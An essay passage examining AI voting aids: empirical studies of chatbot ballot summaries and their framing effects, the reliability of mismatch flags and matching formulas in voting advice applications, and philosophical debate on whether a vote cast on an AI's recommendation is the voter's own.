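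Slight differences in framing can affect readers' opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two historical events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. All then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

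On a five-point scale where 5 is the most liberal, people averaged 3.57 after reading ordinary GPT-4o summaries and 3.47 after reading Wikipedia's. This difference is 0.14 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the immediate effect of Velez and colleagues' slanted chatbot on views of social media. When the researchers had GPT-4o write from a liberal perspective, the difference between its readers and Wikipedia's doubled. Wikipedia's summaries have their own framing, so the experiment can't show that GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were the slanted ones.

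*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) examined attitudes toward a less widely known policy, ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. AI search results that favored either supporters or opponents strongly affected participants' attitudes, but had less effect on people who already knew about ranked-choice voting. This fits the evidence that wording matters most for obscure measures.

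### BallotBot

The closest test on real ballot measures is Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot*. In October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,463 California voters and randomly assigned each to Proposition 32 (a higher minimum wage), 33 (rent control) or 36 (tougher penalties for some drug and theft crimes). Half got the official voter guide's pages on their proposition, and the other half got BallotBot, a chatbot that looked up relevant passages in those pages and based its answers on them. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024 that is now very old.

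The participants first took a five-question quiz, with the guide or chatbot open beside it, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. The answers to the two basic questions were in the first page or two of the guide, and the answers to the three in-depth questions came later. The table shows the guide group's results, and the chatbot column adds the chatbot's estimated effect to them.

| Result | Voter guide | BallotBot | Margin of error for the difference |
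|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% | ±3 points |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% | ±3 points |
| Overconfidence on in-depth questions | 25% | 11% | ±3 points |
| Opened information on another proposition | 7% | 12% | ±3 points |
| Questions answered correctly a week later | 66% | 66% | ±3 points |
| Voted on the assigned proposition | 85% | 84% | ±5 points |
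| Voted yes on Proposition 32 | 66% | 67% | ±11 points |
| Voted yes on Proposition 33 | 53% | 62% | ±13 points |
| Voted yes on Proposition 36 | 53% | 62% | ±12 points |

BallotBot improved accuracy on the in-depth questions by 13.7 percentage points (18%). Its users also answered them about seven seconds faster on average, though this difference isn't statistically significant when the analysis gives very long times less weight.

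Overconfidence, meaning high certainty in a wrong answer, fell by about half, but so did the number of wrong answers. Much of the drop may therefore have come from people making fewer mistakes rather than from people judging their own knowledge better.

The quiz also partly measured how well people could look things up, since chatbot users pasted a quiz question straight into the chatbot in about a third of their exchanges. A week later, 1,169 participants took another quiz without the guide or chatbot, and the two groups did equally well. A language model also graded how well they explained their voting intentions, and the groups again did equally well. People who had chosen to go back to BallotBot during the week scored 9 points higher than its other users, but they may have been more interested.

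BallotBot seems to have made people more willing to look for information. They spent 80% longer on questions of their own, though they were no more likely to report finding an answer. People who had known little about their proposition also asked for less money to answer another quiz question, about 41 cents instead of 47, but only if they had seen their score.

After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but only 218 to 262 people per proposition gave usable answers about their votes. On Proposition 33, the results are compatible with anything from a 5-point fall in support to a 22-point rise. They are only weak evidence that BallotBot didn't influence votes.

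The comparison also couldn't reveal a slant in the guide itself, because both groups relied on it. BallotBot might leave out an important point because the user didn't ask about it. Users asked about nine questions each on average, but someone who asked only how Proposition 33 would affect tenants might not have learned about its possible effect on construction.

### How courts review official summaries

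In Massachusetts, the attorney general must write a "fair, concise summary" of each measure that citizens propose. The summary appears on petition forms, in the voter guide and on the ballot. In her summary of the tax cut, the attorney general wrote that it would lower the rate on income "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income". A separate clause covered interest and dividends but not capital gains, so voters would have thought the rate on capital gains was staying the same. But state law ties the rate on most long-term capital gains to the rate on wages, so both would have fallen.

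Eight voters sued in January 2026, and the state's highest court kept the measure off the ballot in June. Justice Serge Georges (2026) explained in *Lewis Finfer & others vs. Attorney General & others* that a summary can't be one-sided and must give voters a fair idea of the measure's main points. The court will reject a summary that is significantly misleading and likely to influence voters.

The court is more lenient about omissions than about false statements, because voters can learn what is missing from campaigns, the voter guide or the full text. The attorney general doesn't have to mention every side effect, but she must correctly describe the ones she mentions. A court using this test might accept the sentence about tenants and rent control, even though it leaves out the risk to construction.

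The attorney general couldn't correct her mistake, because more than 85,000 people had already signed forms with the unfair summary. According to the Wall Street Journal's *A Massachusetts Ballot Dirty Trick* (2026), 66% of voters in a poll had supported the tax cut. Because of the error, supporters of the tax cut, who hadn't written the summary, didn't get a vote they might well have won.

Still, the eight voters could sue only because everyone had the same summary, with a known author, more than a year before the election. If a chatbot made the same mistake in a million private conversations during the last week of a campaign, nobody would have time to challenge it. There is also less reason to tolerate omissions by a chatbot, since someone who reads only its summary won't see the campaign material that could fill the gaps.

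### Remedies

A chatbot restricted to official sources, as Wahl.Chat is to party manifestos, is easier to audit, but it will also repeat those sources' mistakes. A chatbot that relied on the Massachusetts summary would have misinformed everyone who asked about capital gains. The full text of the measure didn't mention capital gains, so the chatbot would also have needed the existing tax law to spot the error. California's guide is a safer source than a single summary because it includes an impartial analysis, along with arguments and rebuttals from both sides.

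Another remedy is to show voters two summaries, one from each side. *NewsLens* (2026) describes a similar system for news, in which language models interpret a story from opposing political perspectives and the system then lists what all of them left out. Such a list would be useful for ballot measures, since both campaigns may prefer not to mention the same cost.

But equal space doesn't guarantee equal influence. The Journalist's Resource summarizes two survey experiments, with 956 Massachusetts voters and 1,000 US adults, which suggest that campaigns can more easily persuade people to vote "no" than "yes". Two equally long summaries might therefore favor the measure's opponents. They would still show voters that people disagree, which a single summary might not.

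A panel of randomly chosen citizens could also review each summary after hearing from both campaigns. Oregon has used such panels to write statements for its voter pamphlet. A panel can notice that a summary leaves out something ordinary voters care about, which a lawyer checking for false statements might miss. But if 20 people spent four days on each of California's 14 statewide measures in November 2026, the reviews would take 1,120 person-days. A panel could also review only a fixed summary, not the different answers a chatbot gives each user.

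Companies could publish the prompts they give their models. Like a disclosure rule, this would expose a company that had told its chatbot to persuade people, but not a slant that nobody chose. Better prompts may not remove such a slant either, since telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't reduce the biases Cunningham and colleagues found. Having the models summarize each speech separately before combining the summaries helped people who spoke in the middle of the debates, but gaps between parties and languages remained. Outsiders could find such gaps only if a company published the sources and summaries along with the prompts.

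Warning users about bias is easier, but it also makes them discount good information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested warnings on people whose misconceptions a chatbot tried to correct. A strong warning that the chatbot was biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and a milder one by 23%. The warnings therefore left most of the chatbot's influence in place while weakening corrections that would have made people better informed.

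A state could combine several of these remedies by having a language model draft a ballot measure's summary from the measure, existing law and both sides' arguments, then publishing the draft and its sources months before the election. The campaigns and a citizen panel could demand changes, and a court could settle disputes before anyone collected signatures. People would approve the final text, but a language model would still have a role in the official procedure, which Lazar and Manuali oppose. Voters would still ask their own chatbots what the summary meant, and nobody could review those answers beforehand.

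## Telling voters that their vote does not match their values

A mismatch flag comes later than a summary, after the voter has said what matters to her and how she plans to vote. To spot a conflict between the two, the software has to work out which vote fits her values. Political scientists have a measure for this, which they developed to judge how well electorates choose.

### What makes a vote correct

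Most citizens know and care much less about politics than classic democratic theory requires. *Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk, 1997) proposes a more realistic standard, under which citizens do their duty if they vote "correctly" most of the time. A correct vote is the one a person would have cast with full information. The voter's own values determine what is correct, so it can be a vote for any party.

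They first measured it in a mock presidential primary. After participants had voted, the researchers showed them all the available information about two of the candidates and asked whether they would still vote the same way. About two-thirds said yes, and the rest had, by their own judgment, voted for the wrong candidate.

Nobody can put a real electorate through this procedure, so Lau and Redlawsk devised a second measure that works with surveys. It takes a voter's values and priorities from her answers and the candidates' positions from experts, then calculates which candidate fits her best. In the mock elections, the two measures agreed a little over 74% of the time.

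Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (2008), applied the survey measure to the elections from 1972 to 2004. They counted party loyalty, policy, closeness to social groups, the candidates' personal qualities and the sitting president's performance. Their experts were the better-informed half of the survey's respondents, whose average answers they treated as the truth about each candidate. On average, 75.1% of voters chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin in a two-candidate race. The share ranged from just under 51% in 1980 to just over 85% in 2004.

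Voters with the most political knowledge were 20 percentage points more likely to vote correctly than those with the least. People did worse when a third serious candidate ran and when their state's ballot included many referendums. *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* (2013), which covers 69 elections, also found fewer correct votes where more parties were running. Voters therefore seem to need help most on long ballots and in crowded races.

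More information may not be what these voters need. *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice* (Redlawsk and Lau, 2005) compared several ways of deciding in mock elections. The classically rational method, learning as much as possible about every candidate and weighing it all, was usually the least effective at producing a correct vote. A flag would leave the weighing to software and show the voter only the result.

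### From a measurement to a warning

Researchers can tolerate some errors when they estimate how many people in an electorate voted correctly. An AI aid that flags mismatched votes would apply the same measure to individual voters, so each error would be a false alarm or a missed mistake.

Suppose 100 people vote as in the mock primary, 67 of them correctly and 33 not, and the flag is right about 74% of each group. It would warn 24 of the 33 people who had made a mistake, but also 17 of the 67 who hadn't. About two in five warnings would be wrong, and the other nine people who had made a mistake would get no warning.

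The calculation could be as simple as the congruence formula that Atkinson and Saproza used in their simulation of German voters:

congruence with a party = −Σ *w* × |*x* − *z*|

For each issue, *x* is the voter's position, *z* is the party's position and *w* is how much the issue matters to the voter. The software multiplies the distance between the two positions by the issue's importance, then adds up the results. The minus sign means that perfect agreement scores 0 and any disagreement scores less. The software would flag the vote if another party scored higher than the one the voter had chosen.

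Suppose a voter places herself at 6 on taxes, immigration and climate, on a scale from 1 to 11. Party A is also at 6 on taxes and immigration but is at 1 on climate. Party B is at 8 on all three. The table compares the parties in four ways, with equal weights unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Party A | Party B | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the distances | 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | A |
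| Measure the straight-line distance | √25 = 5 | √12 ≈ 3.5 | B |
| Add up the distances, counting climate three times | 0 + 0 + 15 = 15 | 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 | B |
| Count the issues with identical positions | 2 | 0 | A |

The straight-line method squares each distance, adds the squares and takes the square root, so one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones with the same total. If the voter plans to vote for A, software that uses this method will warn her, while software that adds up the distances won't. If she plans to vote for B, the reverse happens. One of the two programs will therefore warn her whichever party she picks, even though she gave both the same answers.

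When the software adds up the distances, B becomes the better match once climate counts for over a third more than each other issue, which is far less than triple. The right method depends on whether the voter minds one big disagreement more than three small ones, and she may never have thought about that.

### Settings the voter doesn't see

Real tools differ in this way. Switzerland's smartvote uses straight-line distance, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat adds up distances, and the Dutch StemWijzer counts agreements. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, tested these and other methods on smartvote's data from the 2019 and 2023 national elections. They found that switching methods could change how often a party appeared among the top recommendations by up to 105%. Smartvote also lets users mark a question as more or less important, but doesn't show next to the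 question that this doubles or halves its weight.

Smartvote's method favors candidates who avoid extreme answers. If all of a party's candidates changed "yes" to "rather yes" and "no" to "rather no", the party would appear in voters' recommendations about three times as often on average. If the method instead added up the distances between answers, the party would appear only 46% more often. A party could therefore reduce how often voters are told that a vote for it doesn't match their values, without changing its policies.

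A flag would also need a rule for when to appear. Berdoz and colleagues knew the preferred party of some voters, and smartvote's best-matching list of candidates came from that party for only 41% of them. A flag that appeared at every mismatch would have warned the other 59%. Some of them may not have known which party suited them best, but a warning that more than half of users receive is easy to ignore.

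In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) analysed real users' answers to StemWijzer, a Dutch voting aid, and found that a majority of those users would have received different advice under another matching method.

Even the distance between two answers is a guess. The Kandidattest, a Danish tool from the news outlet Altinget and the public broadcaster, assumes that "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from neutral. When *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) doubled the first distance, the top candidate changed for 37.7% of simulated voters and the top party for 21.9%, though the voters' and candidates' answers stayed the same. The researchers simulated voters by randomly altering some of the real candidates' answers, because Altinget doesn't keep its users' responses.

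The newspaper Politiken runs a different tool with the same name. For *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026) used a freedom of information request to obtain the tool's table of weights, which run from 0 to 36. In some cases, adding one point to a single weight changed the top candidate for about a quarter of simulated users. Those users answered at random, so the figure is only a rough guide to the effect on real voters.

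The same table adds 6 points of disagreement when a user and a candidate give identical answers to a question of neutral importance, and 12 when the user has marked the question as unimportant. A user who gave the same answers as a candidate to all 20 questions, and left every question at neutral importance, would therefore see a match of only 83%. An aid that warns users about matches below 85% would warn her that this candidate didn't fit her values.

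Such choices seem to matter less when there are only two main candidates. Lau and colleagues tried four ways of combining voters' considerations, and the estimated share of correct votes stayed within 2 percentage points of the average in every election except 1980 and 1992, when prominent third candidates ran. A Danish voter may have more than 100 candidates to choose from, many of them nearly tied, so a small change in the formula can change which one ranks first.

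A voting aid could apply several methods and warn the voter only if all of them showed a mismatch. In the example, she would get no warning for picking either A or B. If she planned to vote for a party at 11 on all three issues, B would be closer to her on each, so she would get a warning under any choice of weights or distance measure. These warnings would be rarer, and voters would have more reason to take them seriously.

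### A flag that relies on a chatbot

A chatbot might not use any fixed formula. Atkinson and Saproza's simulation gives an idea of how a flag that relied on a chatbot would work. Gemini recommended a party to each of 6,022 German voters, who had given their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers used the congruence formula, with party positions from a survey of experts, to compare Gemini's choice with each person's actual vote.

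The party Gemini recommended was a better match than the party they had voted for for just over half of the voters, and a worse match for about 12% of them. Just over a third had already voted for the recommended party. The average gain was equivalent to moving the voter and her party about 1.5 points closer on one issue of the highest importance.

If Gemini had warned each of these voters whose choice of party differed from its own, it would have warned nearly two-thirds of them. About one in five warnings would have pointed to a party that fit the voter worse than the one she chose.

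Atkinson and Saproza also compared Gemini with an expert model, which applies the formula directly and picks the best-scoring party. The two picked the same party for just under 70% of voters. When they differed, Gemini usually chose another party on the same side of politics. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with about 20% for the expert model, and the left-wing Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with about 5%. The AfD gained mostly at the expense of the center-right CDU/CSU and FDP.

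A flag with this slant would tell some center-right voters that the AfD best matched their values. The researchers don't know what caused the slant. Gemini's training data may have included more text about the AfD, or Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. With a published formula, anyone could check which inputs had produced the result.

In a repeat of the whole exercise, 85% of voters got the same recommendation. About one voter in seven could therefore get a different warning, or none, by asking again. The parties' overall shares hardly changed, so repeating the question would not reveal the slant.

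Lau and colleagues classed about a quarter of American votes as mistakes, a far smaller share than Gemini would have flagged in Germany. Germany has more parties, which probably explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that three issues leave out much of what people vote on.

### Good reasons for a mismatch

A voter may agree with B on most issues and still think its leader couldn't run a government. The American measure allows for this because it includes judgments of competence and character. A flag could do the same, but it would need ratings of each candidate's honesty and ability, and voters disagree about those as much as about taxes. Even the American measure captures only part of a candidate's appeal. Its scores correlated at about 0.46 with how warmly voters felt toward the candidates, and the best possible weighting of the same considerations reached only 0.62.

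A mismatch can also be tactical. Someone whose favorite party has no chance may vote for her second choice to keep out a third. Lau and colleagues accept that such a vote can reflect her true preferences, but say that in practice it is hard to tell from a mistake. Lau and Redlawsk checked whether tactical voting had distorted their findings by looking at which candidate people liked best instead of how they voted, and their conclusions held. That is reassuring about the average voter, but a voting aid could still wrongly warn an individual who voted tactically. It could ask about tactical reasons before warning anyone.

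Loyalty is harder to classify. *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* counts attachment to a party as a reason to vote for it, but notes that scholars disagree about whether it should count outside the United States. Suppose a lifelong Social Democrat's views on immigration have moved to the right. Whether a voting aid flags her vote as a mismatch may depend on whether it counts her loyalty as a reason. Defenders of flagging it could say that her loyalty is an old habit she should reconsider. But she may have followed the party for decades and trust it with problems that no questionnaire mentions, such as the next financial crisis.

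Some voters also put democracy ahead of their other political views. In *How to Vote Competently*, Oprea and Stephens propose a standard of competence for elections in which a major candidate threatens democracy, for example by persecuting journalists or advocating violence. Any voting aid that checks only views on taxes, immigration and climate would flag the vote of a conservative who abandons the conservative candidate because that candidate threatens democracy.

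An aid that flags a mismatch between a vote and the voter's stated values treats those values as fixed, as a proxy does, even though the values may be what should change. *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?* (2014) argues that matching people with parties depends on a contestable view of how elections should work. According to Democratic Audit's *When using Voter Advice Applications*, many deliberative democrats reject that view because they think democracy is mainly about changing people's preferences rather than adding them up.

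Suppose a man tells an aid in spring that he wants much less immigration. Over the summer he works alongside refugees, and in autumn he plans to vote for a party that would admit more of them. If the aid flags this vote as contrary to his values, it treats his old answer as his values and his new vote as the error. Defenders of the flag can reply that it only points out a conflict, which he can resolve by changing either the answer or the vote. This reply works only if he can change the answer as easily as the vote, and if the flag's wording doesn't suggest that the vote is the problem.

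Critics can also say that flagging a vote means claiming to know the voter better than she knows herself. That is partly answered by the fact that a flag uses only her own answers, but somebody else chose the questions and so decided what the election is supposed to be about. Fossen and van den Brink examine this problem in voting advice applications in *Electoral Dioramas* (2015). Anderson and Fossen, in *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory* (2014), conclude that developers should either argue for their views on democratic competence, participation and representation or rethink their tools. This would be more pressing for flags, which go beyond a questionnaire's ranking of the parties and tell a voter that she seems to have chosen badly.

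### A question or a verdict

Wording a flag as a question can answer some of these objections. The aid could tell the voter that she put herself at 6 on climate while A stands at 1, and ask whether she has other reasons for preferring A, rather than tell her that her choice of A conflicts with her values and that B suits her better.

A verdict relies on the software's calculation of the correct vote. Asking the voter a question is closer to the mock primary, in which researchers showed people the facts and let them decide whether to stick with their choice. She can then take into account that A's candidate is more honest, that B can't win or that she no longer cares much about climate. She also learns that the warning is based on a single issue, which a verdict might hide.

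Questions won't always lead to more correct votes, though. In the mock-primary example, the flag went to 24 people who had made a mistake and 17 who hadn't. If all of them obeyed a verdict, the number of correct votes would rise from 67 to 74. The table shows what might happen if they were asked a question instead, assuming that about two of the 17 would then abandon a correct vote.

| Response to the flag | Mistakes corrected | Correct votes abandoned | Correct votes out of 100 |
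|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Everyone obeys a verdict | 24 | 17 | 74 |
| A question makes half of the 24 change their vote | 12 | 2 | 77 |
| A question makes a quarter of the 24 change their vote | 6 | 2 | 71 |

The question does better than the verdict only if enough people reconsider. Some will dismiss it, and others will justify the vote they already intended to cast, as some users of the German election chatbot did with their opinions. If the flag were right 90% of the time, voters who always obeyed it would cast 90 correct votes out of 100. The question could match that only if about four in five of the people it rightly warned changed their vote. But voters can't easily tell a flag that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 74% of the time. They also rarely follow matching tools that closely, so the figure for verdicts is a best case.

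Slanted verdicts are more dangerous than merely wrong ones, because the votes they change would tend to help the same party. If the aid asks a question instead, voters have a chance to resist the slant, but the choice of issue can still steer them. An aid that asked CDU voters only about immigration could push them toward the AfD without naming that party. It would be fairer if it showed voters all the issues, including those where their chosen party fits their views well.

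She may also need to know why people disagree about an issue before she can say whether it should change her vote. Short summaries of the arguments could help. Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026), in *Stimulating deliberative democracy through Voting Advice Applications*, studied how adding such summaries to a voting advice application affects users' evaluations of it and the share of answers that take no side.

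With both kinds of flag, a voter who sees no warning may think the software has approved her choice. In the mock-primary example, nine people who had made a mistake would get this false reassurance. An aid could avoid this by asking everyone to compare their vote with their stated values, whether or not it had found a conflict, but that would interrupt many people who had nothing to reconsider.

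## Is a vote cast on an AI's recommendation the voter's own?

A mismatch flag checks whether a vote fits the voter's values. But a vote can fit her values and still not be her own, as when a daughter fills in her mother's ballot exactly as her mother would have. Critics of AI proxies object that this can also be true of a proxy's votes. Whether the objection applies to AI voting aids too depends on what makes a vote her own. It might be hers because she legally cast it, because it expresses what she wants, because she used her judgment, or because she can give reasons for it.

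Suppose a city asks its voters whether to borrow $60 million for a new school. An AI voting aid recommends voting yes, and four voters follow its advice.

- Ruth reads the aid's reasons, thinks about them and agrees.
- Tom doesn't read the reasons. He has used the aid for six years, and whenever he checked its advice, it suited him.
- Nina opens a pre-filled ballot with 26 measures and taps "accept all".
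- Paul reads the reasons and agrees, but the aid didn't mention that the plan would close the small school his daughter attends. He would have voted no if he had known.

All four votes are legally valid, since election officials check who is voting, not how that person decided. The other three questions have less obvious answers. If the aid knows Nina well, her vote may express what she wants better than Paul's does, even though he used his judgment and she didn't. Tom can say why he trusts the aid, but not why the city needs a school. Paul can give good reasons for his vote, but he would take it back tomorrow.

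### What makes a choice one's own

Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates basic autonomy, the standing of any adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one matter, like a smoker who runs her own life but can't quit. So an autonomous person can still cast a vote that isn't her own.

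Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explain autonomy through what people want to want. An addict who wishes she had no craving doesn't govern herself when she gives in to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), on a strict version of this view she does govern herself if she has no objection to the craving, even if she couldn't have resisted it. Ratification then requires only that the voter would, on reflection, endorse letting the recommendation decide her vote, even if she knows nothing about the school.

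Tom passes this test easily. Nina passes if she is content to vote this way, but not if she wishes she took voting more seriously. The Georgia voter who felt lazy after ChatGPT gave him a name may have had the same wish. Frankfurt, as quoted on a Pomona College course page, adds that people can feel unfree when the match between their will and the will they want to have is "only a happy chance". Nina may feel this if she wants her votes to follow her values and they do so only because someone happened to build a good aid.

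A well-known objection is that someone else may have produced the voter's approval. If an aid has told Nina for years that sensible people leave the details to software, her contentment with "accept all" is weak evidence that she governs herself. Asking whether she approves of her own approval doesn't help, because that second approval could have been produced in the same way. Defenders of the view therefore usually add a condition about how the approval was formed.

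Other philosophers require that people respond to reasons. On their view, a vote to ratify a recommendation is the voter's own if she would have voted differently in enough of the cases where she had good reason to. Ruth would probably have noticed a weak argument. Nina would have accepted 26 bad recommendations as readily as 26 good ones. Tom would follow bad advice on this measure but might drop the aid after several bad experiences, so he responds to reasons over several elections. He can do this only if he finds out when the advice was bad, and he can't tell from a new school whether voting yes was right for him.

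Paul's case is harder to judge. He wanted to keep his daughter's school open but voted to close it. He can respond to reasons, but he never got the one that mattered. Some philosophers ask only that people reason well from what they believe, and Paul did. But there is a good argument for the stricter view. Someone who does one thing in the mistaken belief that it avoids another has, in a sense, not authorized what she did.

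But if missing a fact were enough to make a vote someone else's, many ordinary votes would not be the voters' own. In Lau and Redlawsk's mock primary, about a third of participants would have changed their votes once fully informed, but it seems wrong to say that those votes weren't their own. Paul's vote is more plausibly his own but mistaken, unless somebody deliberately kept the fact from him.

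On Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, it matters why the aid left out the closure. Raz sees autonomy as self-authorship, which requires adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Manipulation leaves a person's options alone but distorts how she chooses among them. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that the account is deeply relational, so whether we are autonomous depends partly on how other people treat us. Paul was manipulated if a builder paid the aid's owner to leave out the closure, but he was only unlucky if the aid overlooked a page of the city's plan. He would have seen the same screen and cast the same vote either way, so he can't tell which happened.

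For Raz, then, ratification requires that nobody used the recommendation to bypass the voter's judgment. An honest aid meets this condition even for Nina. But Raz contrasts the autonomous person with someone who drifts through life without choosing, so a lifetime of "accept all" would still fall short of autonomy.

It is also unclear what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* says that people often define it as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but that this definition may be too broad. It could include the marks on a pre-filled ballot, which influence voters without threatening them or giving them a reason.

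Two other views of autonomy are stricter. Some philosophers think people lose autonomy when they put themselves under someone else's command, even if they do so freely. Critics object that this makes autonomy depend on which ways of life the philosopher approves of. Even if the view is right, it counts much more against a proxy than against an aid whose advice the voter can ignore. Others think autonomy requires trust in one's own judgment. On this view, if years of fluent advice have convinced Nina that she could never judge a school measure herself, the aid has weakened her autonomy without deceiving her.

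### Taking a moral view on trust

So far the disputed measure has been about a school, and much of what Tom takes on trust is factual. Philosophers worry more about trusting others on moral questions. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. She can take a friend's word that animals suffer, but it seems odd for her to decide that eating them is wrong just because the friend says so. She may take the friend's advice by weighing the reasons, but if she defers, her judgment rests entirely on the friend's.

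Philosophers have called deferring to a friend on a moral question "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy", according to *A plea for moral deference*. This is puzzling because the friend may well be right, and the person deferring could gain moral knowledge.

Hills answers that knowledge isn't enough, because we also want moral understanding, which consists of several abilities. Suppose the ballot measure would legalize assisted dying for terminally ill adults, and Ruth votes yes because she thinks people should be able to refuse a painful end. If she understands why the measure is right (assuming that it is), she can:

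- follow someone else's explanation of why it is right, and give one in her own words;
- reach the conclusion when she hears the reasons, and supply the reasons when she hears the conclusion;
- do both of these for a similar but different case, such as a patient with severe depression.

Tom, who knows only that his aid recommends a yes vote, can do none of this. He may vote the right way, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills compares this with Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because someone told him to, he does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth. In the talk *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) defends a similar explanation and tests it on cases with artificial moral advisers.

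Several philosophers think this asks too much. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it. She argues that when women he knows call a man sexist, Peter should believe them even if he can't see why. A voter who knows she has a blind spot could have the same reason to trust an aid. Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's word acts for a good reason, even though she doesn't know how it works. Hills replies that the doctor has the expertise in such a case, and that in a moral case the adviser would deserve the credit.

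Paulina Sliwa thinks people's discomfort with moral deference comes from the examples used to illustrate it. Some involve people who don't know that killing is wrong, which is disturbing however they find out. Others involve people who seem to be avoiding responsibility, or controversial questions on which nobody has an obviously reliable adviser. According to McGrath, Timothy Williamson attributes the discomfort to a parochial cultural preference for autonomy. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious because it usually means deferring to an equal.

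Sliwa's point about controversy matters most for voting, because measures that raise moral questions usually reach the ballot when people disagree about them. Even someone who sees nothing special about moral deference should hesitate, though not necessarily refuse, to trust one adviser on assisted dying. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that trusting someone on a moral question may be less than ideal, but questions whether this makes it bad and whether ignoring a reliable adviser would give us more understanding. Hills also accepts that people with poor moral judgment may do better by finding someone to tell them what to do.

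Many recommendations from voting aids fall outside this debate because they aren't moral claims. "Given what you told me, a yes fits your values" is a claim about the voter and the measure. She supplied the values herself, so believing it is closer to trusting a factual report, though she knows her values better than the software does. The moral objection applies when the aid weighs her values for her, for example by deciding how much a dying patient's wishes should count against the risk that relatives will pressure others to die. Nearly every recommendation on a hard question involves some such weighing.

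An aid can also help voters acquire the understanding that Hills values. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. Ruth's case fits this account, because she took reasons from the aid and worked through them herself. An aid could encourage this by asking a voter to apply its reasons to a slightly different case before she accepts them.

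### Deference in a democracy

A vote helps impose a decision on other people, so they have an interest in how the voter chose. Lafont (2020) argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that citizens owe a justification to everyone they coerce. Under the secret ballot, nobody can demand a justification from a particular voter, but on this view her reasons still aren't purely private.

Lafont mainly objects to blind deference, which can mean three things. Deference is politically blind if a person has no reason to expect the adviser to decide as she would if she had the relevant information. It is reflectively blind if she has no reason at all for choosing that adviser. It is informationally blind if she knows nothing about the issue. Lafont accepts informational blindness, since people can use shortcuts and still govern themselves, but not political blindness. A voter who picks candidates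 by tossing a coin is politically blind, because she has no reason to expect the winners to decide as she would.

Tom knows nothing about the school, but he isn't politically blind if the aid's past advice matched his values. Paul isn't either, because he had reason to expect a match, even though he was wrong. Nina has some reason to expect a match if she once answered questions about her values and asked the aid to follow them, but not if she just accepts whatever marks appear.

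Tom's case changes if he trusts the aid because he thinks it is wiser than he is. Lafont would call his deference politically blind even if he had good evidence of the aid's wisdom, because a wise decision could still go against his values and interests. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has objected that some people want correct decisions above all, and that such people govern themselves when they follow whatever procedure is most likely to produce those decisions.

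Lafont replies that knowing a decision is probably correct doesn't tell people what else they would have to believe if they accepted it. Suppose someone accepts gene editing of human embryos because a reliable source approves of it. The editing might be permissible because it is harmless, or because the benefits to many outweigh the risks to a few. Only the second reason would commit her to accepting similar risks in other policies. To make the decision her own, she has to fit it together with her other beliefs, which nobody can do for her. Lafont concludes that you can obey decisions blindly but "cannot blindly make them your own".

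This reply seems to require more than Lafont's definition of blindness does. Tom has good evidence of a match, but he hasn't worked out how the school measure fits with anything else he thinks. Lafont can say that he could work this out, because the decision follows from values he already holds, whereas someone who defers to a wise stranger may find that the stranger's decision doesn't fit with their own views at all.

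The definition also does little to separate aids from proxies. The owner of a digital twin that has learned their views has reason to expect its votes to match those views, perhaps better reason than Tom has. But Lafont denies that free consent makes deference democratic. People who authorize a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they can change their minds later. So the owner's right to switch off a proxy wouldn't alone make its votes acceptable.

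Thomas Christiano offers a more generous standard, in which citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off, while politicians and experts work out the means. In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a response to Lafont, he raises the challenge, among others, that citizens are often ignorant of politics and seem to decide "on slim grounds". This division of labor makes such ignorance less damaging, because people can know what they want from schools without knowing how cities borrow.

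A voting aid could work the same way. Tom might tell it that he wants smaller classes and would accept up to $100 a year in extra taxes to get them, and let it judge whether this measure is a good way to do that. If he never gives a figure, the aid has to decide how much tax smaller classes are worth, and so chooses part of the aim. An aid also can't collect all of people's aims in advance, because they often notice an aim only when a proposal threatens it. Paul never told the aid that he wanted to keep his daughter's school, because it hadn't occurred to him that anyone might close it.

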